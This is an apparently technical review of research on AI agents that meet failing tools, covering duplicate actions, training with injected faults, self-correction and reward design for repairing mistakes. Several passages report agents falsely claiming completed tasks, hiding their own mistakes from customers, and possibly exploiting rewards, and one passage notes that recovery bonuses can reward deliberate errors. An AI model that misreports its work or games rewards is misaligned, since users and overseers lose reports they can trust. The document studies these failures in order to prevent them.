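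Waiting works if the agent knows how long a request can take. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a rule that waited 120 seconds before checking gave the right result in 99% of rollouts. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour gave the right result in only 84%, and the average rollout took 50 simulated minutes.

A better remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the agent attaches to a request so that the service acts only once on requests with the same label. When Li added key support to every tool that needed it, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of rollouts with no change to their instructions. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key.

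An agent cannot refund the same charge twice in this test, because a second call to the refund tool has no effect. The financial risk is a double charge. Whether the headphones shop could issue a refund twice also depends on how its refund tool works.

With a slow request, a builder again has to separate judgement from luck. Of the variation in duplicates that Li's analysis explains, differences between models account for 53% when checking can reveal what happened. When it cannot, they account for 8% and the design of the tool accounts for 81%. A lost confirmation plus a reliable way to look up refunds is therefore a fair test of an agent's care, while a slow request to a tool without keys mostly tests the tool, unless the grader also accepts asking a person for help. When a tool offered no way to check, the stronger models escalated in 87% of the relevant rollouts and duplicated the action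 in 13%. The duplication rate was about 30% when they could check and trusted a result that was out of date or premature.

A builder also cannot rely on the agent's own account. In 90% of the rollouts that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Can the agent tell what went wrong?

*Beyond Function Calling* gives some idea of why agents fail. Its test contains 1,106 tasks with five kinds of fault: outdated tool descriptions, inputs that get lost or altered on the way to a tool, tools that crash or time out, results in an unexpected format, and sources that conflict. The best of twelve models solved 51.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. Five models also attempted a sample of 200 tasks with working tools, and scored roughly 35 to 50 points higher.

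The researchers then gave those models, after a failed attempt, either ten more rounds of interaction or a brief description of the fault. The extra rounds raised scores by 3.5 to 11.5 points, and the description raised them by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, reached 52% with more rounds and 84% with the description. The researchers conclude that agents often know how to recover from a fault but fail to identify it.

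That is plausible, but the experiment may overstate it. The researchers ran a recovery route for each candidate task to confirm that it led to the right answer. This proves that someone who knows the route can solve the task, but not that an agent could have worked out the fault from what the tools returned. Some of the benefit of the description may come from information that even a highly skilled agent could not have found.

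An informative error message may have little effect if it appears in the tool's result rather than in the user's message. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. In their first study, when a temporary error appeared in the tool's result, as it normally does, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was the right response. When the researchers moved the same error text into a note in the user's message, those five models almost always chose the right next action.

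Replacing a failed call with advice could also do harm. After errors that no retry could fix, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped 95% of the time when the conversation was unaltered. When Woo and colleagues replaced the failed call with a note advising that retrying would not help, the model stopped 2% of the time. When they kept the failed call and added the same note as a new message, it stopped every time.

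A recovery score can therefore depend on how the surrounding software presents an error as well as on the model. It is less clear how much this matters for stronger models. Li ran several of them in three commercial agent programs and a minimal one, and the choice of program made almost no difference to duplicates. But those programs may have presented errors in similar ways, whereas Woo and colleagues deliberately changed the presentation. A tester can avoid the question by presenting errors exactly as they will appear in real use.

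An agent can also have false information before it calls any tool. In the shop, this might be a help page describing a refund procedure that no longer works. In *Beyond Blind Following*, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave agents correct, faulty or no guidance on tasks that always remained solvable. In a navigation task, GPT-4o mini reached its goal 63% of the time with correct directions, 32% with none and 19% with wrong ones, so it would have done better to ignore the wrong directions. GPT-4.1 mini did better with wrong directions (72%) than with none (30%).

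In a dungeon game where players must craft a weapon to defeat a boss, GPT-4.1 mini won 70% of the time with the correct recipe and only 12% with a wrong one. Human players won 44% of the time with wrong guidance, but only five people took part and they attempted only some of the tasks. Letting the model try up to three times, and reflect in writing on what went wrong after each failure, did not raise its 12% success rate with the wrong recipe.

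## What training with injected failures changes

Agents perform much worse when tools fail, so several research groups have trained them with failing tools. The trained agents cope better with failures, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the injected faults, how much any RL training would have produced, and whether a page of written instructions would have worked as well.

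### Disturbing some of the rollouts

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, present a training method called NoisyAgent. It adapts group-relative training as follows:

1. At first every rollout is clean. Later, a growing share of each task's rollouts run under disturbed conditions, up to a maximum of half.
2. In a disturbed rollout, another language model interferes with the user or the tools. The simulated customer may be vague, change her mind or add irrelevant detail. A tool may return an error, a truncated result, a false one or one padded with useless text. The customer's goal stays the same, so the agent should still be able to complete the task.
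3. For each kind of disturbance, the procedure subtracts the success rate of the disturbed rollouts from that of the clean rollouts on the same tasks. Once the gap is below 0.05, it makes this kind of disturbance more common and more severe.
4. The procedure computes advantages separately for the clean and the disturbed rollouts of each task.

The last step changes what the agent learns from a success. Suppose the agent attempts the headphones refund eight times. The four clean rollouts score 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the four disturbed ones score 1, 0, 0 and 0. All eight rewards together have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Taken separately, the clean rollouts have a mean of 0.75 and the disturbed ones have a mean of 0.25, and each group has a standard deviation of about 0.43.

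| Rollout | Advantage, pooled | Advantage, separate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1 | +0.58 |
| Clean failure | −1 | −1.73 |
| Disturbed success | +1 | +1.73 |
| Disturbed failure | −1 | −0.58 |

With separate groups for clean and disturbed rollouts, a refund completed despite a faulty lookup counts three times as much as an ordinary one, and a failure under bad conditions counts for less than a failure under good ones. Pooling and separating differ even more if all four clean rollouts succeed and all four disturbed ones fail. Pooling then gives every disturbed rollout an advantage of −1, which discourages whatever the agent did after the fault, although there is no example of what would have worked better. Separate groups give every rollout an advantage of zero. This avoids misleading the agent, but the agent also learns nothing from the task in that round. Uniform scores are more common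 in small groups than in large ones.

Chen, Cai and colleagues expect the separation to stabilise training, but they do not test the method without it. It can't be essential, because in Bench2Robust, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues at Amazon pool eight clean and eight faulty rollouts of each task, and their agent also improved.

### Better under noise, and slightly better without it

The NoisyAgent experiments use GRPO and two later variants, DAPO and GSPO, as comparison methods. According to the paper's appendix, all three used only clean environments for training. The table shows average success rates over four test runs for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on two τ²-Bench domains and their disturbed counterparts in AgentNoiseBench.

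| Training | Retail, disturbed | Retail, undisturbed | Telecoms, disturbed | Telecoms, undisturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 35.3% | 21.1% | 22.6% |
| GRPO | 30.5% | 46.1% | 31.6% | 37.3% |
| DAPO | 29.4% | 44.5% | 34.2% | 39.5% |
| GSPO | 31.8% | 46.5% | 34.4% | 39.0% |
| NoisyAgent | 36.4% | 47.6% | 38.4% | 40.8% |

GSPO is the fairest comparison, because NoisyAgent is GSPO with disturbances added. On the retail tasks, adding disturbances raised the score by 4.6 points under noise and 1.1 points without it. Across six domains and two model sizes, NoisyAgent beat GSPO by 1.3 to 7 points under noise and by 0.5 to 3 points without it. Any one of the smaller gains could be chance, but NoisyAgent scored higher in all twelve comparisons without noise. These results are not independent, however, because they come from one model of each size tested in six domains, and the paper reports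 repeated tests but no repeated training.

In the retail results, the untrained model kept 68% of its undisturbed score under noise. It still kept 68% after clean RL with GSPO, but kept 76% after training with NoisyAgent. Training with disturbances improved both the agent's score and the share of it kept under noise, while clean training improved only the score.

Two features of the experiment probably inflate these numbers. AgentNoiseBench comes from an overlapping group of researchers and uses much the same list of disturbances, so the agent trained on the kinds of noise it was later tested on. According to the appendix, training also used tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, the two benchmarks used for the results, although the main text describes a synthetic task set. If training and test tasks overlapped, all the trained models would score higher than they would on new tasks. The comparison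 between them would be less affected, since they all trained on the same tasks.

The agent's behaviour changed as well. On disturbed retail tasks, the untrained model made 13.9 tool calls on average, the GSPO model 13.7 and the NoisyAgent model 11.4, while the agent's replies roughly doubled in length. In one example, a customer wants to return a keyboard and a mouse from two orders. The untrained agent finds both orders and gets her agreement, but then starts recommending desk lamps and never processes the return. The trained agent returns both items. Chen, Cai and colleagues found 23 retail tasks on which only the trained agent succeeded under noise. In 78% of them, the untrained agent had collected everything it needed but failed to take the final action. This comparison was with the untrained model, so clean RL might have fixed some of the same failures.

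Meituan, whose researchers also worked on NoisyAgent, used a similar approach on its much larger LongCat model, gradually adding more types and levels of noise. This raised the model's scores on noisy tests more than RL without noise did. On the ordinary tests, the released model, which was trained with noise, scored 88.2 on τ²-Bench and 29.3 on VitaBench, compared with 87.1 and 28.6 for the run without noise. These differences are too small to credit to the noise, but they suggest that a 560-billion-parameter model can also train with noise without getting worse at ordinary tasks.

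### When every rollout is disturbed

Chen, Cai and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time, using Qwen3-8B on food-delivery tasks from VitaBench.

| Version | Disturbed tasks | Undisturbed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| Fixed level of difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| No disturbances | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Disturbances in every rollout | 13.25% | 14.75% |
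| No training | 11.75% | 13.75% |

Disturbing every rollout was worse than disturbing none, even on the disturbed test, and removed nearly all the benefit of training. A likely reason is that an agent that rarely succeeds gives RL little to reinforce, and a model that completes only 14% of deliveries under good conditions has few successes to lose. The gradual increase in difficulty seems much less important, since removing it lowered performance by only 1.5 points. But the procedure needs clean rollouts to measure the gap that controls this increase, so the version that disturbed every rollout may have lost the gradual increase as well as the clean rollouts.

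A different experiment found no such harm. Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 4,000 single-turn tool-calling examples disturbed by typos, decoy tools or misleading tool descriptions. They trained one version only on disturbed examples and another on a mixture, about half of it clean. Both scored about 46% on disturbed tests, compared with 40% after training on clean examples, and their scores on clean tests were within two points of each other.

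The tasks may explain the difference. A misspelt request for one tool call still has one right answer, which the model can often give. In a long conversation, disturbances accumulate, and the agent can lose the whole reward by failing to recover once. The share of rollouts that can safely be disturbed therefore probably depends on how often the agent still succeeds when disturbed. A builder can measure this before training.

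### Training compared with written advice

The Amazon researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 937 retail tasks and held back 402 for testing. They began with the retry scenario and at most two random faults per rollout, then raised the limit to five and added the switch and no-path scenarios.

Their reward shows how much a builder has to specify once tools can fail. A completed task earns up to 1, with less for conversations longer than 12 turns. A failed task earns up to 0.3, depending on the share of required actions the agent took. Without this partial credit, all rollouts of the same task would have had the same score for 38% of the training tasks.

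Three identical calls halve the reward and four reduce it to zero. These penalties guard against an agent learning to repeat itself endlessly. Without a further constraint that kept the model close to its starting point, repetition grew to more than 80% of its behaviour within 30 rounds, by the researchers' measure, and training collapsed. But the penalties also halve the reward for some sensible retries, such as when an agent meets two faults in a row and succeeds on the third identical call.

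Chen, Nguyen and colleagues also wrote optional guidance for the agent's instructions. It lists how often earlier attempts recovered from each error on each tool, names alternative tools, and gives rules, such as retrying at least once and transferring the customer only after retries and alternatives have failed. The table shows the held-out results. In the last column, the agent also had five extra tools that provided other ways to get the same information.

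| Version of Qwen3-4B | Working tools | Faulty tools | Faulty tools, extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no guidance | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| RL, no guidance at test | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Guidance, no RL | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| RL and guidance | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Neither RL nor guidance noticeably changed the score with working tools. With faulty tools, guidance raised the score by 16.8 points and RL raised it by 6.3. This weakens the case for buying faulty environments, because a company could add the guidance to its agent's instructions in an afternoon and gain more than twice as much as from a training run on eight high-end processors.

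The RL setup makes the case for training look weaker still. The model had the guidance in its instructions throughout training, because without it the model rarely recovered from a fault, which left RL little to reinforce. The 6.3 points therefore measure what the model retained from guided practice after the researchers removed the guidance, not what an agent would learn from faults alone.

However, the test also favoured the guidance, because the software updated the recovery statistics after each test task according to whether the agent had passed. A real shop rarely learns so quickly and reliably whether a task succeeded. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, guidance raised the score from 23.2% to 41.6% with these updates and to 37.8% without them. Most of the gain without updates came from the rules and the list of alternative tools, which raised the score to 33.7% even when the statistics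 carried no information.

Training and guidance can be combined. On the original tools, adding RL to guidance raised the score by another 3.9 points. The total gain was 20.7 points, close to the sum of their separate gains, 23.1. With the extra routes, RL added only 1.9 points to guidance, which is within the variation between test runs. RL and guidance had more similar effects on the larger Qwen3-8B. Its score under faults rose from 33.3% to 37.4% with RL, 39.3% with guidance and 41.4% with both. With the extra routes, it did slightly better with RL alone (42.2%) than with guidance alone (41.2%).

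Training and guidance also seem to help with different faults. The table shows pass rates for the 4B model by type of failure.

| Failure | Untrained | With guidance | With guidance and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server error | 6.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% |
| Timeout | 12.4% | 32.5% | 38.1% |
| Authorisation error | 13.5% | 25.9% | 36.1% |
| Schema drift | 14.9% | 27.5% | 40.0% |
| Factual error | 33.8% | 29.2% | 39.8% |

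A rule to try again helps when a tool reports a server error, but it doesn't help an agent notice that an $80 refund appears as $70. Guidance lowered the pass rate for factual errors by 4.6 points, and RL then raised it by 10.5 points. If this gain held up, it would be the best argument for training, because nobody can write a simple rule for faults that give no warning. But the figures have no margins of error, and a silently corrupted result does not always affect whether the agent passes.

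At lower fault rates, training and guidance together prevented most of the drop in scores. When 5% of calls failed, the trained model with guidance scored 62.2% and the untrained model 53.2%, compared with about 64% when all tools worked. However, guidance increased the untrained model's token use under faults by more than half, partly because the agent kept working on tasks it would otherwise have abandoned.

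### Why ordinary GRPO helped in one experiment only

In NoisyAgent, training with GRPO without disturbances raised the model's score on disturbed retail tasks from 24.1% to 30.5%. In the Amazon experiments, the model trained with "vanilla GRPO" scored 23.0% under faults, while the untrained model scored 23.2%. Ordinary RL seems to provide some robustness in the first case but none in the second.

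The two runs may not be comparable. The NoisyAgent baselines trained in clean environments, but Chen, Nguyen and colleagues do not state whether their plain GRPO run used working or faulty tools. More importantly, GRPO improved the clean score only in the NoisyAgent experiments, where the retail score rose from 35.3% to 46.1%. In the Amazon experiments, the clean score went from 65.3% to 64.9%, even though 937 of the 1,339 test tasks were also training tasks. Because the Amazon run produced no measurable improvement with working tools, it provides little evidence about whether such an improvement would carry over to faulty ones.

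Qwen3-4B may have had little left to gain on the clean retail tasks. It already scored about as well on them as models many times its size, and even the full Amazon recipe left its clean score unchanged. If the plain run did use faulty tools, it may also have failed because the model had no guidance and rarely recovered. Both explanations are compatible with the NoisyAgent result. Clean RL would then help under faults when it makes the agent better at the job in general, and do little for an agent already near its limit on clean tasks.

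This is still a guess, because the Amazon team reports no run of its full recipe with only working tools. The comparison between NoisyAgent and GSPO is better evidence that practising with faults matters, because the two differ mainly in the disturbances.

### Teaching recovery by example

RL can only reinforce recoveries that the agent sometimes makes, but supervised fine-tuning can show it recoveries that it might never produce. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) took records of tool use from an existing collection, inserted failures, and cut each record off at the failure. GPT-5 then wrote continuations that recovered from the failure or ended the task properly, which produced more than 50,000 training examples. The training loss gives extra weight to the text that follows a recovery label, so the model learns the corrective steps most strongly.

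When a tool fails at run time, PALADIN also finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures and applies the recovery action listed with it. The researchers compared this with several alternatives. One was an agent with no recovery training but with a critic, a second model that checked each tool call and could look up recovery actions in a prepared list. The table gives recovery rates, which the researchers define as the share of individual failures the agent recovered from, rather than the share of faulty rollouts that succeeded.

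| Model | Untrained | Trained on successes | Trained on recoveries | Critic with a list | Trained on recoveries, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 76.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 81.7% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 89.9% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 63.4% | 79.8% |

For three of the four models, training on examples of recovery helped far more than training on examples of success. For Llama, both helped about equally, each raising the recovery rate from 21.8% to just under 50%. For all four models, the critic with a prepared list did better than recovery training without lookup, and training combined with lookup did best. The main results of the Amazon experiments had the same order, with a different training method and different models.

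The training also made false claims of success less common. Untrained Gemma made them after 71% of failures, and the full system did so after about 17%. An agent that tells a customer her refund is on its way when the tool has failed does more harm than one that gives up, so this reduction may matter more than the recovery rate.

All these numbers should be treated with caution. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results against guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies, so a model could score well partly by imitating GPT-5's habits. The paper also gives two different task success rates for Gemma, 78.4% and 87.4%. Vuddanti and colleagues report that PALADIN handles errors it has never seen well, but their recovery rates for those errors are identical to those in their main results, so the claim is hard to assess.

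### Other faults and other jobs

A builder can't inject every fault that an agent will meet, so it matters how much training on some faults helps with others. Zhou and colleagues measured this. After clean training, their small model chose correctly in 18.8% of cases with misleading tool descriptions. Training on typos and decoy tools raised this to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that included misleading descriptions raised it to 30.3%, nearly three times the improvement over clean training.

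The training helped less on other kinds of task. Without guidance, the Amazon model, which was trained only on retail tasks, gained 2.7 points under faults on airline tasks, 1.5 on a general tool-calling test (three tasks out of 200) and 0.9 on telecoms tasks. Guidance written for the new domain again helped more, raising the untrained model's airline score by 5.9 points. Each RL model came from a single training run, so it is unclear whether a second run would reproduce even these small gains.

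Most of the models in these experiments are also small by current standards, at 3 to 32 billion parameters. The stronger models in Li's tests rarely failed after a single plain fault, so simple retry training would help them little. They have more to learn about handling delayed requests, which often led them to act twice.

Retry training could make that problem worse. Zhou and colleagues' model became more robust to runtime errors, which were absent from its training, mainly by giving up less often. Cases in which it made no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. Retrying after an explicit error is always safe in the Amazon environment, so an agent there has no reason to check first whether a refund went through. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that training for persistence could encourage excessive retrying against real services. A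 limit on repeated calls reduces that risk but doesn't teach the agent to check. To teach checking, some of the timeouts in training would have to occur after the refund had gone through, and the grader would have to count the refunds.

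## Learning to repair one's own mistakes

When a refund request fails because the payment service is down, the shop's records stay as they were, and the agent can try again or find another way. But if the agent refunds another customer's $80 keyboard instead of the headphones, the records are now wrong, and the tool's success message gives no sign of the mistake. To repair it, the agent has to correct the records and tell the customer what happened.

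Deleting the wrong call from the agent's context would not help, because the other customer would still have the money. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) argues that such deletions make things worse. A tool fault can also cause damage. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested small models with software that repeated any call that returned an error. When an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the software duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

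### How often agents repair damage

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collects 129 mistakes that agents made on their own in three public tests: τ²-Bench, AppWorld (a set of simulated everyday apps) and BFCL (scripted requests that require a series of tool calls). In one case, the agent enabled roaming on the wrong phone line and received a success message. The researchers saved the conversation and the stored data right after each mistake and had 12 models continue from that point, with four levels of help.

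To recover completely, the agent had to undo the mistake, damage nothing else and finish the task. If there was a customer, the agent also had to tell them about the mistake and make no false claims.

| Help given | All models: mistake undone | All models: complete recovery | GPT-6.1-sol: mistake undone | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice that an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
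| Which action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

Most models did no better when they knew which action was wrong, so failing to notice the mistake is only part of the problem. The recovery rates understate the models' ability, because 15 of the mistakes could not be undone and the researchers did not know whether another 57 could be. On the τ²-Bench and BFCL mistakes with a known fix, the best model completed 54% of recoveries with a plan. Most models also had to repair a mistake another model had made, so the test measures the ability to repair mistakes in general more than the ability to repair one's own.

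Ordinary scores did not reflect many unrepaired mistakes. Of 84 AppWorld attempts that passed the original test, 40 left the mistake in place, including some with a duplicate payment. Most models also rarely disclosed the mistake. On τ²-Bench, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about it in 74% of its runs without a plan, but no other model did so in more than 6%.

### Early attempts to teach self-correction

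Researchers first studied this problem on mathematics, where a mistake exists only in the model's text. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve math problems and then to fix any error in each answer, without saying whether there was one. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first answer to 41.4% on the second, because it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

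Training the model to imitate its own successful corrections did not solve this. Its accuracy still dropped from 55.4% on the first answer to 41.2% on the second. The training examples all contained an error, so the model could not learn from them when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples in which a correct answer stayed the same eliminated the drop, but the second answer was only 0.4 points more accurate than the first. In a related experiment, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of recorded mistakes but worse at correcting new mistakes of its own.

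Ordinary RL also failed to teach correction, even when the reward depended only on the second answer. Both answers improved, but the gap between them did not widen. A model can earn that reward by learning to correct mistakes, or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Both strategies can score equally well on the training problems, and the model learned to repeat its answer.

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards good second answers and penalizes first answers that differ much from the original model's, so that there are still mistakes to correct. The second trains the model on both answers and adds a bonus for improvement between them. The final model scored 60.0% on the first answer and 64.4% on the second, a gain of 4.4 points, or 22 of the 500 test problems. Without the first stage, the gain was 2.2 points.

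*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that this recipe's first-stage penalty made training collapse in small models, with the reward falling to zero. Training did not collapse for a model that had supervised fine-tuning first. This fits the earlier evidence that RL needs some successful repairs to reinforce.

Another line of work put mistakes into the pretraining data. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems. In some of the solutions, they inserted wrong steps, which could not yet be computed, and followed each with a marker that withdrew it. On one set of hard problems, accuracy rose from 78% with flawless solutions to about 94% when there was a 50% chance of a wrong step before each correct one. Both models saw the same amount of text, so the model trained with mistakes saw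 fewer problems.

The models did not learn to make mistakes just to correct them. Even when the training text had a 20% chance of a wrong step, they withdrew fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average. Excluding the wrong steps from the loss made little difference, whereas Lauffer and colleagues' larger bug-fixing model did much better when its own turns were excluded. One possible reason for the difference is that Ye and colleagues chose the wrong steps at random, so there was no consistent error to learn.

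The timing mattered more. A model that had trained only on flawless solutions could not learn to correct mistakes through a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights. Full fine-tuning worked, but needed about as much data as the original training. Detecting mistakes was much easier. With only a small adjustment, a model trained on flawless solutions could identify bad steps with 99% accuracy. Like the SecondChance results, this suggests that knowing about a mistake and fixing it are separate skills.

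### Starting in the middle of a failure

Suppose an agent refunds the wrong order in 10% of rollouts and repairs 5% of those mistakes. Only 0.5% of rollouts contain a repair, and a group of eight has about a 4% chance of including one. If the builder saves the state right after a wrong refund and starts all eight rollouts there, the chance rises to 34%. The rollouts also start from the same mistake, so differences in their rewards reflect how the agent responded to it.

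Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, apply this idea to tool calls:

1. The agent attempts a task several times, and ordinary GRPO updates it.
2. The procedure collects the failed attempts. A second model, the error simulator, reads each wrong call alongside the correct one and writes the error message that a real system might return.
3. The procedure adds the wrong call and the message to the conversation, and the agent makes a new group of attempts from that point. GRPO compares these attempts only with one another.

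The agent practices on the newest failures first, which keeps the practice close to the mistakes it currently makes. This addresses the problem Kumar and colleagues found with recorded mistakes.

The training set has only 630 instances, each containing a conversation up to some point and the correct next call. Claude Sonnet 4 generated about 2,000 full conversations. The researchers split these into single decisions and kept only those on which two other models agreed.

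On BFCL, Zhang and colleagues' method raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate after execution errors by 5.7 points on average. The model's overall accuracy was 28.75% before training, 42.75% after ordinary GRPO, and 46.75% with their method, so ordinary RL accounts for most of the total improvement. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that ordinary RL helps with repair. Given the same 191 conversations ending in a failed call, an RL-trained model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model.

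An agent's recovery rate may fall even as the agent improves, because once it stops making easy mistakes, it has only hard ones left to recover from. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report how often the agent succeeds without any error, which rose by 1.75 points. Their method scored 46.75% and ordinary GRPO 41.75% when both used the same number of updates and the same compute per update, so extra compute does not explain the gain.

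The simulator is a weak point because it sees the correct call and might reveal it. The researchers instructed it to describe the problem without giving the answer. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rate how well its messages avoided leaks, and the average score was 4.88 out of 5 on familiar kinds of task and 4.83 on new ones. Two people also checked 100 messages and judged 96% of them free of leaks. However, the definition of a leak is debatable. The paper's example of an acceptable message says that a parameter "expects value OPEN", which comes close to stating the correction.

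A better check replaced every message with the same generic error. Qwen3-8B then scored 44.0%, so practising from failures helped even without hints, but more than two-thirds of the four-point gain depended on specific messages. With the original messages, the agent practised on more informative errors than many real tools provide. This does not make the test scores unfair, because the test does not use the simulator.

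Fission-GRPO leaves a larger gap in the case of the wrong refund because it never carries out the wrong call. If the agent tries to refund the keyboard, the simulator might reply that the order contains no headphones, and no refund is issued. The agent learns to read an error and send a better call, but it does not practise noticing or undoing damage from a call that returned a success message.

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded agents failing at long office tasks on a simulated desktop, then replayed the actions to rebuild the state up to 25 steps after the mistake. In the failures they annotated, the mistake typically became visible only 17 steps after the agent made it.

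The researchers produced training examples by having a model continue from these damaged states, with increasingly specific hints, until it completed the task. If it never did, a teacher model supplied the solution. The researchers then removed the hints and fine-tuned the model on about 8,600 of these repairs. On new damaged states, the share of mistakes it noticed rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, and its average score for partial completion rose from 5.0% to 16.1%. It also completed more tasks from a clean start. On one test, its success rate in three tries rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from practice at long tasks in general.

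A builder who starts rollouts from damaged states should also start some from undamaged ones. If every practice conversation contains a mistake, the agent may learn to reverse correct refunds, much as Gemini learned to change correct answers to wrong ones.

### Turning failures into new tasks

Builders can also use failures to decide which tasks to write next. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) automates this with three roles. The Solver is the agent in training. Every 12 batches of rollouts, the Controller, a language model, looks for patterns in the Solver's failures and compares them with what the Solver already does well. The Proposer then writes up to ten new tasks that target the weaknesses. To make sure each task is solvable, it first carries out a working sequence of tool calls, then writes a customer request that those calls would fulfill.

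If the Solver kept refunding the wrong order, the Proposer might invent customers with several orders of similar headphones in different colours. Early in training, the Solver often failed because it skipped steps. Later failures included acting without the confirmation that the shop's rules require.

The table shows how often Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded on the τ²-Bench retail tasks. General RL used a fixed set of tasks written in advance.

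| Starting model | No RL | General RL | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | 69.0% | 74.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 74.3% | 68.1% | 78.1% |

General RL made the fine-tuned model worse. The researchers suggest this may be because the model repeated tool calls or exploited the reward. SENTINEL improved the fine-tuned model by 3.8 points, or about four of the 114 tasks. The comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from targeting, because SENTINEL also gave the agent a steady supply of new tasks. A run that added untargeted tasks at the same rate would separate the two effects. The experiments also cover only one model and one kind of work.

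SENTINEL's tasks begin with an undamaged database, so they mainly teach the agent to avoid wrong refunds. An agent trained this way may learn little about what to do after issuing one.

### Why a bonus for recovery backfires

An environment builder who wants agents to repair more of their mistakes might add a reward for doing so. Suppose a correct final database earns a reward of 1, and the agent gets another 0.5 if it made a mistake and repaired it. In a group of eight rollouts, four get the refund right the first time, two make a mistake and repair it, and two leave the mistake in place.

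| Rollout | Reward with bonus | Advantage | Reward for final state only | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right first time (4) | 1 | +0.23 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, then repaired (2) | 1.5 | +1.15 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, not repaired (2) | 0 | −1.61 | 0 | −1.73 |

With the bonus, training reinforces a repaired mistake five times as strongly as a refund that was right from the start. The wrong refund before the repair gets the same advantage, so training reinforces it too. The problem grows as the agent improves. If four rollouts are right the first time and the other four repair their mistakes, the rollouts that were right the first time get an advantage of −1 and the repaired ones get +1.

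Scoring only the final state removes this incentive. An agent that repairs 80% of its mistakes then earns 1 if it makes no mistake and an average of 0.8 if it makes one, so it has reason both to avoid mistakes and to repair them. With the bonus, it would earn an average of 1.2 after a mistake.

SCoRe has a bonus of this kind. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward, apart from a penalty for drifting from the original model, is

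r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1. At α = 2, two right answers earn a reward of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3. The model does not seem to have learned to give wrong first answers for the extra reward, since its first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus. The penalty for drifting may have helped prevent this, but builders should not assume the same result in longer training.

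Penalizing damage at the same rate as repair is rewarded also removes the incentive to make mistakes in order to fix them. If the agent loses 0.5 reward for a wrong refund and regains 0.5 for reversing it, it gains nothing by making the mistake. Another solution is to start rollouts after the mistake. Every attempt in the group then begins with the same damage, so the agent can get more reward for repairing it well but not for causing it.

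Final-state scoring works only if the grader checks the whole state. A grader that checks only for the headphones refund would give full marks to an agent that left the keyboard refund in place. The grader should also wait until the run ends before awarding points. In Dokme and colleagues' test, agents with a repair plan undid the mistake at some point in 84 BFCL runs, but later brought it back in 13 of them.

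The database also does not show whether the agent was honest. An agent that silently reverses a mistaken refund leaves the same records as one that explains the mistake to the customer. If that explanation matters, the grader has to read the messages as well.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Sah and colleagues classify the effects of tool calls as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. In the shop, the agent may be able to cancel a pending refund. Once the money has arrived, it can only compensate with a new charge, if the shop's rules allow that. It cannot unsend an email telling the other customer about her refund. A grader that compares only final balances gives a cancelled refund and a compensated one the same score, although in the second case the other customer received $80 and then had it taken back.

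If no permitted action can recover the money, a grader that requires the database to match the original correct one gives every rollout 0. An agent that refunds the headphones and reports the mistake then scores the same as one that hides it, and the model learns nothing from either. When a rollout starts after an irreversible mistake, the target should be the best result still possible. Here, that means the headphones refund is complete, no further damage is done, and someone at the shop knows about the lost $80.

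The builder therefore has to know which mistakes can still be fixed. Dokme and colleagues checked this before testing any model, either by carrying out a repair or by proving from the environment's code that none existed. They found a repair for 57 of the 129 mistakes, proved that 15 had none, and could not settle the other 57. If this is hard in a simulation whose code can be inspected, an agent in a real shop will often be unsure whether a mistake can be fixed.

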